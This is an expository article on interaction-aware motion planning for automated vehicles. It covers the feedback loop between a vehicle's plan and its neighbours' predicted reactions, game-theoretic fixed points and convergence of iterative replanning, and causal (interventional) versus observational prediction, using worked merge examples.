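# The feedback between a vehicle's plan and its neighbours' predicted motion in cooperative driving, and when neighbours can be predicted independently

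## Predicting neighbours and planning a vehicle's motion

An automated vehicle plans its motion several seconds ahead, using a forecast of where the surrounding vehicles will be. But those vehicles may move differently depending on what the automated vehicle does. This can make joining a motorway from an on-ramp easy or hard, depending on the traffic.

*Interaction-Aware Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles* (Burger, 2022) begins with light traffic. A car nears the end of a ramp while one other car approaches in the lane it has to join. The merging car needs to know the other car's position and speed and the remaining length of ramp, and it needs a reasonable guess at whether the other car will hold its speed for the next few seconds. It can then easily choose whether to accelerate and merge in front or slow down and merge behind, and the other driver barely has to do anything.

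At rush hour the same lane carries dense traffic with narrow gaps. Positions and speeds are no longer enough to determine whether a car on the ramp can merge, because some driver has to make room for it and may do so only after seeing it start to move across. People manage this without much thought. As Burger describes, they nudge towards the next lane and hope that the driver behind will slow down. A planning program has to calculate its motion using a prediction of what the driver behind will do, which depends partly on the motion the program chooses.

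The subject vehicle, which many papers call the ego vehicle, is the one whose motion the program plans. Its neighbours are the vehicles close enough to affect its plan or be affected by it. The subject vehicle is usually automated, but *A Methodology of Cooperative Driving based on Microscopic Traffic Prediction* (Kerner, Klenov and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term for human-driven vehicles.

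### The predict-then-plan pipeline

Most automated vehicles divide the work of driving among programs that run in a fixed order. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, give the order as perception, prediction, then planning. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, call this order the predominant arrangement in modular systems. Burger calls it "predict-then-plan", or the pipeline.

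The cycle starts when cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) locate the neighbours and track their speeds. Some of this information can also arrive by V2X ("vehicle-to-everything"), radio communication between vehicles or between vehicles and roadside equipment. The US Department of Transportation's *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* describes devices that continuously exchange speed, position and other data.

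A prediction program then forecasts where each neighbour will be at a series of future moments, up to a limit called the prediction horizon. Yadav and Meisen use a horizon of 6 seconds in half-second steps. The planner in *Efficient Hybrid Hard–Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) plans 3 seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second.

The planner then searches for a trajectory, which specifies both a path along the road and when the vehicle reaches each point on it. In traffic, timing is most of the problem. One trajectory may take the vehicle safely in ahead of a lorry, while another along the same path hits it. The planner chooses among the physically possible trajectories using a cost function, a formula that gives better driving a lower number. The function typically adds up several terms, such as discomfort and slow progress, which can conflict,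 as in Burger's example of wanting both to drive fast and to save energy.

Put as an optimisation problem, in a slightly shortened version of Burger's notation, the planner looks for

$$\xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi} J(\xi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \xi(0)=x_{\text{init}}, \quad \xi(T)\in X_{\text{goal}}, \quad \xi(t)\in X_{\text{free}}(t) \ \text{ for all } t\in[0,T].$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $J$ is the cost function, $x_{\text{init}}$ is the vehicle's current state, $X_{\text{goal}}$ is the region it has to reach, and $T$ is the length of the plan. A further constraint, omitted here, limits the motion to what the vehicle can physically do. The neighbours enter through $X_{\text{free}}(t)$, the set of states allowed at time $t$, which excludes states where the forecast places a neighbour. In the pipeline, the forecast fixes these excluded states before the search begins, so they don't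 change with the trajectories the planner tries.

Many systems also split planning into two layers. The first picks the manoeuvre, for instance which gap to merge into, and the second works out a smooth trajectory for it. This split helps because most numerical optimisers improve a starting guess in small steps, and small steps cannot turn a trajectory that merges in front of a lorry into one that merges behind it without going through trajectories that collide with the lorry.

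Whether a gap is large enough is often a question about time headway, the time a vehicle needs to cover the gap to the vehicle in front at its present speed. Kerner and colleagues compute it as

$$\tau = \frac{s-d}{v},$$

where $s$ is the spacing between the two vehicles with one vehicle length included, $d$ is that length, and $v$ is the speed of the vehicle behind. In their simulations of an automated car turning onto a priority road in a city, the car may merge without stopping only if the vehicle behind it ends up with a headway of at least 2.0 seconds and the car itself has at least 0.5 seconds to the vehicle ahead. If everyone drives at 50 km/h, that comes to about 28 metres behind and 7 metres in front, so the car needs a hole of 35 metres plus its own length.

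The simulations in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (2009) use a desired time gap of 1.5 seconds for cars and 2.0 seconds for trucks. At 50 km/h, 1.5 seconds is about 21 metres. A steady column of cars at that spacing never leaves a gap that satisfies the merging conditions, so the car on the side road can merge only if a car in the column slows down.

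### Replanning

The vehicle drives only the first small piece of the trajectory it has found, then measures, forecasts and plans again. Control engineers call this model predictive control. They also call it receding-horizon control, because the end of the plan moves forward with the vehicle.

Burger uses a simple example to explain why a vehicle discards most of each plan. For a car in the middle of its lane on a straight road, the best plan is to hold the wheel straight. But a car that followed this plan for long enough would leave the road, because side wind and an uneven surface push it off line and the plan doesn't correct for them. New measurements every fraction of a second provide the correction. The later part of the plan is still useful because it shows that the first part leads somewhere safe. Yadav and Meisen compare this to a human driver who thinks through a whole route across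 traffic but commits only to the next movement of the wheel.

In the scheme of Kerner and colleagues, new measurements might arrive every 0.1 to 1 second, and each one makes the previous forecast and the control values computed from it obsolete. The computation therefore has to take much less time than the interval between measurements. With an interval of 1 second, their traffic model forecasts the motion of about 30 vehicles in less than 0.005 seconds.

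### Simple and learned forecasts

The simplest forecast, that every neighbour continues at its present speed, is hard to beat over very short horizons. Burger puts the limit at around one second. Until then, a vehicle's present state largely determines its motion; after that, the driver's intention matters increasingly. Yet planners still use constant-speed forecasts successfully over longer horizons. On nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from recorded driving, Distelzweig and colleagues report that the strongest planners among those that reason about other vehicles still used constant-velocity forecasts.

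Car-following models add the observation that drivers respond to the vehicle in front. The most cited of the classic ones is the Intelligent Driver Model, published in 2000, which Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) review in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*. It gives the acceleration of vehicle $n$ as

$$a_n = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v_n}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s_n^*}{s_n}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s_n^* = s_0+\max\left(Tv_n+\frac{v_n\,\Delta v_n}{2\sqrt{ab}},\,0\right).$$

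The driver's speed is $v_n$ and the desired speed is $v_0$. As $v_n$ approaches $v_0$, the middle term grows and the acceleration fades, at a rate set by the exponent $\delta$. The last term produces braking, based on a comparison of the actual gap $s_n$ with a desired gap $s_n^*$. The desired gap is made up of a minimum distance $s_0$, a distance for the desired time headway $T$, and an extra allowance when the vehicle is closing in on its leader at a relative speed $\Delta v_n$. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the maximum acceleration and the comfortable deceleration. Running the model forward step by step from the measured positions and speeds gives a forecast. Kerner and colleagues forecast this way with a different, more elaborate traffic model.

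Learned forecasts come from neural networks trained on recorded traffic. A network takes in the vehicles' recent tracks, and usually a map, and returns several possible futures, often with a probability for each. Some networks forecast each vehicle separately, and others forecast all of them jointly. Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking the Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning-Based Automated Driving* that the number of ways to combine separate forecasts grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, and that many of the combinations make no sense. Joint forecasting avoids this problem. The planner then has to account for several futures at once. The planner in *Efficient Hybrid Hard–Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC* computes a single trajectory and applies the constraints from every future to it.

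For all their differences, these forecasts usually have one thing in common, which is that the subject vehicle's plan is not among the inputs. A forecast of that kind is a non-interactive prediction. Hagedorn and colleagues write the prediction task as estimating

$$P(\overline{Y}\mid \overline{X}, I),$$

the probability of the future trajectories $\overline{Y}$ given the past states $\overline{X}$ and scene information $I$ such as the map and the traffic lights. The past states commonly include those of the subject vehicle. So a non-interactive prediction can take account of a neighbour that has already begun to brake for the subject vehicle, and of the fact that the subject vehicle is sitting on the ramp. It has no access to what the subject vehicle will do next.

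A more sophisticated predictor does not by itself make the forecast depend on the vehicle's plan. *ProDrive* (2026) notes that learned predictors such as MultiPath++ model the interactions among vehicles, but that planning is generally still a "downstream consumer" of their output. The car-following model is entirely about reactions, but each driver in it reacts to the vehicle ahead in the same lane. While the subject vehicle is on the ramp, it is not ahead of anyone on the motorway, so the forecast for the motorway is the same whether it plans to merge or to stop.

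### Reacting and anticipating

A vehicle that replans several times a second can appear to an onlooker to be negotiating for space. Suppose the subject vehicle drifts towards the motorway lane for reasons unrelated to the driver behind, who then slows down. The next measurement shows a slower neighbour, so the vehicle forecasts a wider gap and plans to move into it.

Burger calls interactive behaviour of this sort "purely reactive". It is an undesigned result of replanning. The planner could not have chosen the drift in order to open a gap, because it used the same forecast for every candidate trajectory, and the gap was closed in that forecast. Hagedorn and colleagues make the same criticism of the whole sequential design, which accounts for the traffic's influence on the subject vehicle but not the subject vehicle's influence on the traffic.

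Replanning faster does not let the planner account for how neighbours will respond to the subject vehicle's plan. It shortens the delay between a neighbour's action and the subject vehicle's response, but the neighbour still has to act first. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, more accurate forecasting does not solve this problem either. A forecast may be exactly right about what the motorway traffic will do while the subject vehicle waits on the ramp. When the planner uses the same forecast to judge a merge, the forecast may be wrong even if the prediction program has no fault. At rush hour, this can leave the car standing at the end of the ramp.

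Burger, whose thesis aims to replace this pipeline, grants that separating prediction from planning is a good approximation in many traffic situations and greatly reduces computation. In light traffic, the approaching driver would have done much the same thing regardless of the vehicle's plan.

### Cooperation with and without radio

Most people would call a motorway driver cooperative for slowing down to let someone in, but engineers have tried to define the term more exactly. *Structuring Cooperative Behavior Planning Implementations for Automated Driving* (Ulbrich, Grossjohann and colleagues, 2015) reports a definition by Michael Düring and Patrick Pascheka, under which an agent behaves cooperatively towards another if, in a situation that couples the two, it "knowingly and willingly increases the total utility" compared with a reference utility. The behaviour must also go beyond what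 the law or physics forces on the agent, so braking to avoid a crash with a car that has already cut in does not count.

Düring and Pascheka (2014), in *Cooperative decentralized decision making for conflict resolution among autonomous agents*, simulated pairs of automated vehicles on a highway and used mean-square acceleration as each vehicle's cost. As an invented example, suppose that a merging car without help has to brake at 3 m/s² for 4 of the next 6 seconds, while a car on the motorway carries on undisturbed. Their costs are 6 and 0. If the motorway car instead brakes at 0.6 m/s² for the whole 6 seconds, and the merging car can then keep its speed, the motorway car's cost is 0.36 and the merging car's is 0. The total cost falls from 6 to 0.36, so the total utility rises, and the motorway car has cooperated by accepting a small increase in its own cost.

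Whether a manoeuvre counts as cooperative depends on the reference, which is what one thinks the vehicle would otherwise have done. Ulbrich and colleagues mention a vehicle that breaks off a lane change because another vehicle has suddenly appeared in the target lane. This could be called cooperation, since it spares the other driver some stress, or a basic feature that any lane-change program ought to have.

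The definition does not mention radio. Ulbrich and colleagues treat V2X as one channel among several, alongside the indicators, the horn, flashing headlights and the car's movement, such as driving close to the lane marking to signal a lane change. Other writers use the term more narrowly. For Kerner and colleagues, cooperative driving usually needs a network that connects the vehicles. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), a reference document from the engineering society SAE International, ties its term to communication between machines, which may share their state or intentions or seek agreement on a plan. SAE adds that it does not mean to suggest that automated driving needs such cooperation to be safe.

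The wider sense is more useful for prediction, because a driver who makes room after seeing a car edge over changes their motion in response to that car, just as a driver who receives a radio request does. Kerner and colleagues, whose method relies on radio requests, describe the general problem when they discuss where else the method would work. The neighbours' motion can depend on the subject vehicle's behaviour, which itself depends on the neighbours' motion. Without cooperation, they consider their forecasts usable "at least" when the neighbours' predicted motion does not depend on the subject vehicle's. This makes independence a sufficient condition but leaves open how much dependence a forecast can tolerate before the plan based on it fails.

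## The circular dependence between plan and prediction

In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) call the mutual dependence of plan and prediction a circular dependency. Mathematically, it is a pair of equations with two unknowns, which can have one solution, several or none.

### The loop as two equations

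Let $\xi$ be the subject vehicle's trajectory, as before, and let $\eta$ be the neighbour's. The plan is the trajectory with the lowest cost given the neighbour's predicted motion, and the predicted motion is the neighbour's reaction to that plan:

$$\xi=\arg\min_{\xi'}J(\xi',\eta),\qquad\qquad \eta=R(\xi).$$

The reaction function $R$ gives the neighbour's motion for each possible motion of the subject vehicle. It could be a car-following model, a neural network that takes the plan as an input, or the solution to the neighbour's own optimisation problem.

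A plan and a prediction that satisfy both equations form a fixed point. If a program predicts how the neighbours will react to such a plan and then replans using that prediction, it gets the same plan.

When the neighbour also chooses its motion by minimising a cost, the fixed point is called a Nash equilibrium. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) defines it for vehicles as a set of trajectories in which no vehicle can lower its cost by changing only its own trajectory. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (Zhao, Sun and Wang, 2023) similarly models human drivers in left turns across oncoming traffic, treating each driver's trajectory as the best one given the other's.

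Non-interactive prediction replaces the reaction equation with a fixed forecast, $\eta=\eta_0$. The planner can then solve the one remaining equation in a single pass.

Planning first and then predicting how the neighbours will react doesn't help, because the program makes the plan without knowing their reactions. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that this order only reverses the one-way dependence.

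### A merge with four outcomes

Here is an invented example, small enough to solve by hand. The subject vehicle is about to join the motorway just ahead of a neighbour, and the merge needs 1.5 seconds more separation than the two will have if neither changes speed. The subject vehicle can arrive $a$ seconds earlier by accelerating. The neighbour can arrive $y$ seconds later by easing off. Whatever they don't cover between them is the shortfall, $r=1.5-a-y$. Their costs are

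$$J_S=a^2+r^2,\qquad\qquad J_N=\tfrac{2}{3}y^2+r^2,$$

with $S$ for the subject vehicle and $N$ for the neighbour. Each pays for its own effort and both pay for a tight gap. The factor of two thirds makes a second of delay somewhat cheaper for the neighbour than a second of hurry is for the subject vehicle. Setting the derivative of each cost to zero gives the best responses:

$$a=0.5\,(1.5-y),\qquad\qquad y=0.6\,(1.5-a).$$

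The subject vehicle makes up half of what the neighbour leaves uncovered, and the neighbour makes up 60% of what the subject vehicle leaves uncovered. The formula for $y$ is the reaction function.

With non-interactive prediction, the planner predicts $y=0$, so it chooses $a=0.75$ and expects a shortfall of 0.75 seconds. The driver behind then sees the subject vehicle coming and gives up 0.45 seconds, which cuts the shortfall to 0.3 seconds. The merge is easier than predicted, but the subject vehicle has already accelerated harder than it needed to.

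A stricter planner that rejects every merge with a predicted shortfall above 0.5 seconds would reject this one and never measure the real shortfall, which would have been 0.3 seconds. Mustafa and colleagues connect such failures with the frozen robot problem, in which a planner that ignores its own influence becomes too cautious or stops altogether.

Substituting the neighbour's formula into the subject vehicle's gives $a=0.3+0.3a$. The fixed point, where the prediction is correct, is therefore $a\approx0.429$ and $y\approx0.643$.

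A leader-follower planner instead substitutes the neighbour's reaction function, $y=0.6(1.5-a)$, into the cost before minimising it. The shortfall becomes $0.4(1.5-a)$, and the lowest cost is at $a\approx0.207$, to which the neighbour responds with $y\approx0.776$. At the fixed point, the subject vehicle's choice is the best one if $y$ doesn't change. The leader-follower planner includes the neighbour's response, which makes up 60% of any reduction in the subject vehicle's effort, so it chooses a smaller effort for the subject vehicle.

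Finally, a joint plan minimises $J_S+J_N$. The answer is $a=0.5$ and $y=0.75$, with costs of 0.3125 and 0.4375.

| Outcome | $a$ | $y$ | Shortfall | Subject vehicle's cost | Neighbour's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interactive | 0.750 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.653 | 0.225 | 0.878 |
| Fixed point | 0.429 | 0.643 | 0.429 | 0.367 | 0.459 | 0.827 |
| Leader-follower | 0.207 | 0.776 | 0.517 | 0.310 | 0.669 | 0.979 |
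| Joint | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.438 | 0.750 |

The subject vehicle makes most of the adjustment under non-interactive prediction but very little as a leader, and the neighbour's cost is three times as high in the second case. The leader-follower plan also leaves the smallest gap and has the highest total cost, so in this example the two vehicles together would do better if the planner ignored its influence on the neighbour than if it exploited it.

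Research on full-scale planners supports this. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 review, reports that driving is more aggressive when predictions are conditioned on the vehicle's plan than when they are not. Engle and colleagues object that leader-follower games give one player an unfair advantage. But the size of the effect depends on the cost functions. In *Deep Interactive Motion Prediction and Planning*, Vazquez, Liniger and colleagues (2022) warn that a leader-follower planner may overestimate its influence, yet in their simulated lane change it produced almost the same plan as a planner that searched for a fixed point.

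The joint plan is better than the fixed point for both vehicles, because at the fixed point each vehicle weighs its effort only against its own share of the harm from a tight gap, although the effort helps both. But each vehicle can do better for itself by giving less than the joint plan requires. If the neighbour gives its planned 0.75 seconds, the subject vehicle does best with 0.375 instead of its planned 0.5. If the subject vehicle gives 0.5, the neighbour does best with 0.6. If the subject vehicle follows the joint plan and the neighbouring driver responds selfishly, the subject vehicle's cost is 0.41, which is higher than at the fixed point. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) raises this objection to joint planners in general, since they assume a shared intent that real traffic may lack.

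*How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues, 2022) measures how much vehicles lose by settling for a fixed point. It uses the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the example, this is 0.827/0.750, or about 1.10. The paper estimates the ratio for simulated merges and intersections with two to four vehicles, using driving programs trained by trial and error. Some programs learned separately, each for its own vehicle, and others learned to control all the vehicles together. The estimates ranged from 1.16 to 1.41, with the highest for a two-vehicle merge. The true ratios may be higher, because the training runs may not have found the worst equilibria.

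Zanardi and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the ratio for a simplified class of driving games. The bound approaches 1 as each vehicle's private costs, such as comfort and progress, increasingly outweigh the cost of being near others. The vehicles then hardly affect one another, so coordinating them brings little benefit.

### Solving the loop by repeated correction

A program can look for the fixed point by making a plan from a prediction, predicting the reaction to that plan, and repeating. In the example, starting from the non-interactive prediction $y=0$ gives plans of 0.75, 0.525, 0.458 and 0.437, which approach the fixed point at 0.429. Each round multiplies the error by 0.3.

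That factor is the product of the slopes of the two best responses, $(-0.5)\times(-0.6)$. In general, if the responses are $a=c_1+s_1y$ and $y=c_2+s_2a$, an error $e_k$ in the plan after round $k$ becomes

$$e_{k+1}=s_1s_2\,e_k,$$

so the corrections converge from any starting point if $|s_1s_2|<1$. When the responses are curved, the same test applies to their slopes at the fixed point, and it guarantees convergence only from nearby. Economists use the same test for competing firms. *Stability of Cournot duopoly games with isoelastic demands and quadratic costs* (2021) applies it to two firms that keep adjusting their output to each other's.

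Now suppose that both vehicles overreact, with the same fixed point as before but slopes of $-1.25$ and $-1.2$, whose product is 1.5. A plan that starts at 0.529, a tenth of a second too high, moves to 0.579, then 0.654, then 0.766. It keeps climbing until the subject vehicle does all the adjusting, while a plan that starts a tenth of a second too low falls until the subject vehicle does none. Drivers might react like this when they compete to go first and each presses on at the slightest hesitation from the other.

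If the slopes have opposite signs, the error also changes sign every round. *Learning in Markets* (2021) analyses a contest of this kind between two firms of unequal ability. If the abler firm is less than about 5.8 times as able as the other, their efforts spiral in to the equilibrium. At that ratio their efforts circle the equilibrium, and at higher ratios they move away from it.

A common remedy is damping, or moving only part of the way to each new answer. With a step of size $w$, the factor multiplying the error changes from $s_1s_2$ to $1-w+w\,s_1s_2$. With $w=0.5$, a product of $-1.5$ becomes a factor of $-0.25$ and the loop converges quickly, but a product of $+1.5$ becomes $1.25$, so the plan still diverges, though more slowly.

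There is another way to prove convergence, which doesn't involve slopes. In some games a single function, called a potential, falls whenever any player improves its own cost. The merge has one:

$$\Phi=a^2+\tfrac{2}{3}y^2+r^2.$$

As the vehicles take turns responding, the potential $\Phi$ falls from 1.125 to 0.788, 0.686 and then 0.656, approaching its minimum of 0.643 at the fixed point. The shortfall appears once in the potential but twice in the total cost $J_S+J_N$, so the gap is smaller at the fixed point than in the joint plan.

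*Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends this argument to vehicles that also restrict one another's available trajectories. *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions on the costs, the iteration gets within a chosen tolerance of an equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. These results depend on a cost structure that a predictor trained on recorded traffic does not provide, so its users have to test experimentally whether the loop converges.

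### Convergence with an imperfect predictor

Börve, Murgovski and Laine ran that experiment in simulation in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning in Dense Highway Traffic* (2023). A tractor with a trailer drives in the middle lane of a motorway and has to reach the right lane before an exit 250 metres ahead. The gaps between vehicles in the right lane are shorter than the tractor and trailer together, so at least one of those vehicles has to make room.

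Their method adapts distributed model predictive control, which engineers designed for groups of controllers that can communicate. Each controller plans for its own machine, sends its solution to the others and replans using theirs. Human drivers send no solutions, so Börve and colleagues put a predictor in their place. At every time step the program works as follows:

1. It takes the plan from the previous time step, shifts it forward, and predicts how the neighbours will react to it.
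2. It finds the best plan for that prediction, holding the prediction fixed.
3. It blends the new plan with the old one, predicts the reaction to the blend, and blends that prediction with the previous prediction.
4. It adds up how much the plan and the prediction have changed. If the total is below a tolerance, the loop has converged. If the total has grown since the last round, the program stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2, for about 15 rounds at most.

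The blending damps the updates by moving only $1/(M+1)$ of the way to the new answer each round, where $M$ is the number of surrounding vehicles. With four vehicles, that is one fifth. Because step 2 holds the prediction fixed, the optimiser doesn't have to calculate how the prediction would change with the plan. The predictor can therefore be any program that accepts a plan as input, including a neural network that the optimiser can't differentiate.

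Börve and colleagues compared this method with a controller that kept prediction and planning decoupled, in 100 randomly generated scenarios. The predictor was the simulator's own driver model, with random noise at three levels added to the neighbours' accelerations. The costs below are percentages of the highest cost.

| | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, decoupled | 97.3 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
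| Cost, coupled | 66.0 | 71.8 | 74.1 |
| Convergence rate of the coupled method | 87.0% | 64.1% | 17.4% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.41 | 2.68 | 2.38 |

Coupling cut the cost by about a quarter to a third, mostly by making the lane changes smoother and more direct. It made little difference to whether they succeeded, since both controllers completed at least 98% of their lane changes and collided in at most 2% of scenarios.

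The cost stayed low at the highest noise level, even though the loop rarely converged there. The small merge example suggests why. A planner that makes one correction and then stops, at $a=0.525$, has a cost of 0.428 once the neighbour has reacted. That is about four fifths of the improvement from the non-interactive cost of 0.653 to the fixed point's 0.367. Most of the benefit comes from taking the reaction into account at all, and much less comes from repeating the correction until the plan and prediction agree.

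The average number of rounds is low at every noise level, but at the highest level the loop usually didn't settle, so the low average there isn't evidence of quick convergence. The changes never grew from one round to the next, which Börve and colleagues take as evidence that the method does not diverge. But the program stops as soon as the changes grow, so the design largely guarantees that result. Börve's later thesis, *Towards Safe and Efficient, Interactive Planning with Learning-based Optimal Control* (2026), lists a proof of convergence among the open questions.

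A loop can converge to the wrong answer. Suppose the predictor in the merge example assumes the neighbour will make up 30% of the remaining gap, when the driver really makes up 60%. The error is now multiplied by 0.15 each round, half the previous factor, so the loop converges faster. It settles on $a=0.618$ and a predicted $y$ of 0.265, but the driver's actual $y$ is 0.529. Convergence shows that the plan and the prediction agree with each other, but it is no evidence that either agrees with the driver. The test by Börve and colleagues could not show how much this matters, because their predictor contained the correct driver model. They suggest trying learned predictors trained on real traffic next.

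### Two fixed points

The merge example has a single fixed point because it assumes that the subject vehicle goes first, but the order is often what is in dispute. Suppose that two vehicles approach a spot that only one can pass at a time, and each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the one that waits loses 2 seconds and the other loses none. If both wait, each loses 5 seconds, and if both go, they crash. Each vehicle's best response is to go if the other waits and to wait if the other goes, so there are two fixed points, "I go" and "you go".

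Repeated correction can't settle which of them is right, because it only confirms the prediction the program started with. If the program first predicts that the neighbour will wait, it plans to go, and the predicted reaction to that plan is that the neighbour waits. If it first predicts that the neighbour will go, it plans to wait, and the predicted reaction is that the neighbour goes. Either way the loop converges after one round. If both vehicles update at the same moment, the loop may not converge at all, because they can alternate between "both go" and "both wait". *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) gives an example from car racing in which repeated best responses cycle in this way.

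More realistic models behave similarly. *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level* (2020) simulated a merge using repeated best responses and found two equilibria, one with the merging vehicle in front and one with it behind. Under conditions that usually led to a front merge, random starting points occasionally led to a rear merge. According to *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026), the passing order a solver finds depends partly on its initial guess, or warm start. When Zanardi and colleagues repeated their training from scratch, the vehicles learned to cross the same intersection in different orders, which the researchers call different "driving cultures".

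A planner could instead work out both fixed points and take the one with the better objective value. Börve and colleagues do something similar for lane choice. They optimise separately for staying, moving left and moving right, then compare the objective values. But "I go" is the better fixed point for whichever vehicle is doing the calculation. In the racing example, if each player assumes the equilibrium that is best for itself, the two cars collide. Giving way can also fail. Zhao and colleagues describe a car waiting to turn left that doesn't detect that an oncoming driver is giving way, so neither moves.

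The evidence conflicts on whether replanning clears up such mismatches within a second or two. *ALGAMES* (2021), which presents a solver for games of this kind, describes a test in which each simulated driver began from a very different initial guess. Most mismatches disappeared quickly, for instance because one of the equilibria soon required more than the vehicle's controls or the width of the road allowed. In the remaining cases, each driver's solution stayed much the same and the disagreement persisted. In simulations by Engle and colleagues, every vehicle recomputed, at each step, the equilibrium that was best for itself, and almost all of the scenarios ended in a collision.

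The most likely explanation is that the two tests created different kinds of disagreement. The drivers in the *ALGAMES* test differed only in where they started, and nothing renewed their disagreement after that. In the test by Engle and colleagues, each vehicle used a selection rule that favoured itself, which renewed the disagreement at every step. If this is right, frequent replanning can repair an accidental mismatch but not a persistent conflict over who goes first.

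The vehicles need something beyond the two equations to settle that conflict. The racing paper proposes a "rules of the road" convention, in which both players respond to multiple equilibria by adopting the one that is best for the car in front. Engle and colleagues have every vehicle pick the equilibrium that minimises the same overall cost, which works only if all of them use that cost. Vehicles with radios can agree on an order. Without a convention or a radio, a vehicle can estimate from its neighbour's motion which equilibrium the neighbour is following and switch to that one, as *ALGAMES* suggests for mismatches that persist.

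## Two ways to condition a prediction on the subject vehicle's plan

Planners often get their reaction function from recorded traffic. A neural network learns to predict how the neighbours moved, given the scene and the trajectory that one driver went on to take. On the road, the planner gives the network a candidate plan in place of the recorded trajectory. But the recorded driver chose that trajectory partly in response to the neighbours. A driver may have accelerated because the other car was already slowing down, and a network trained on such cases can wrongly predict that accelerating will make another car slow down.

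### Three forecasts of the same neighbour

Let $x$ be the scene when the forecast begins, $u$ the subject vehicle's plan and $y$ the neighbour's motion. Three different distributions can describe what the neighbour will do:

- $p(y\mid x)$ is the non-interactive prediction. It averages over whatever the subject vehicle might do.
- $p(y\mid x,u)$ describes how neighbours moved on the occasions when a driver in the subject vehicle's position drove $u$. It treats the plan as something observed, so "observational prediction" is a convenient name for it.
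- $p(y\mid x,do(u))$ is the interventional prediction. It describes what the neighbour will do if the subject vehicle drives $u$ regardless of the neighbour's behaviour.

The "do" notation, from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, means that someone sets $u$ from outside. This cuts the link between $u$ and whatever normally determines it, and leaves everything else to work as usual.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the difference with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so the expert's choice is evidence of what the box contains. In a record of the expert's choices, the probability of a prize given that the expert opened box 1 is 1. Someone who opens box 1 without knowing where the prize is will find it half the time. That is the probability given *do*(box 1), because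 a blind choice is not evidence of what the box contains.

In an invented traffic example, the subject vehicle is waiting to pull out across a neighbour's path. Half of all neighbours ease off in the first half second of the forecast, and these always give way. The other half hold their speed. Recorded drivers watch for this, so they pull out 90% of the time when the neighbour eases off and 10% of the time when it doesn't. A neighbour that held its speed gives way 40% of the time if the driver pulls out, and drives through if the driver waits.

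| Prediction | Probability that the neighbour gives way |
|---|---|
| Non-interactive | 0.52 |
| Observational, subject vehicle pulls out | 0.94 |
| Interventional, subject vehicle pulls out | 0.70 |

A planner using the observational prediction would put the risk of the neighbour not giving way at 6%, when it is really 30%. It would also overestimate its own influence. Only 10% of neighbours gave way when the recorded driver waited, so the planner would estimate that pulling out raises the probability of giving way from 10% to 94%, when it actually raises it from 50% to 70%.

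The two calculations differ in one term. With $z$ for whether the neighbour eases off,

$$p(y\mid x,u)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,u,z)\,p(z\mid x,u),\qquad p(y\mid x,do(u))=\sum_z p(y\mid x,u,z)\,p(z\mid x).$$

The observational prediction uses the share of easing neighbours among the cases where drivers pulled out (90%), while the interventional prediction uses their share among all cases (50%).

If the scene data already show that the neighbour is easing off, then $z$ is known and both formulas give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues show that the same holds for the boxes once the prize is visible. A planner can't rely on this, because a plan covers several seconds. The recorded driver kept responding to the neighbour throughout that time, and measurements taken at the start don't include the neighbour's later movements.

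### Two cars 15 metres from a crossing

Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, simulated a human-driven car and a robot car approaching a point where their paths cross. Each starts 15 metres from the crossing, the human car at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s. Both normally follow the Intelligent Driver Model, with random noise added to the acceleration. Every 0.2 seconds, priority goes to the car that would reach the crossing sooner at its current speed, and the other car treats the crossing as a place to stop. The human car has priority at the start because it is 1.9 seconds from the crossing and the robot is 3 seconds away.

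The robot then carries out an aggressive plan whatever the human car does, accelerating at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. If the human car held exactly 8 m/s, the robot would gain priority after 0.75 seconds. By then the human car would be 9 metres from the crossing and would have to brake at about 3.6 m/s² to stop in time, more than twice the model's comfortable deceleration of 1.5 m/s². If it didn't brake, the two cars would reach the crossing about an eighth of a second apart.

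Tang and colleagues compared the two predictions over the next two seconds, using 10,000 simulated trials. In the observational prediction, the human car always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot executes the plan, the human car sometimes fails to yield, and some trials end in a collision. When it does yield, it starts braking much later than in the observational prediction.

Their method for calculating the observational prediction, likelihood weighting, makes it clear what happens to the collisions. The program runs the simulation with the robot fixed to its plan, and then weights each run by how likely a human in the robot's place would have been to drive that way:

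$$p(y\mid x,u)\ \propto\ p(y\mid x,do(u))\ \prod_t p(u_t\mid x,u_{<t},y_{<t}).$$

Here $u_{<t}$ and $y_{<t}$ are the two cars' movements before step $t$. Without the weights, the runs give the interventional prediction. With them, runs in which the human car keeps going and the cars collide get almost no weight, because a human in the robot's place would have braked.

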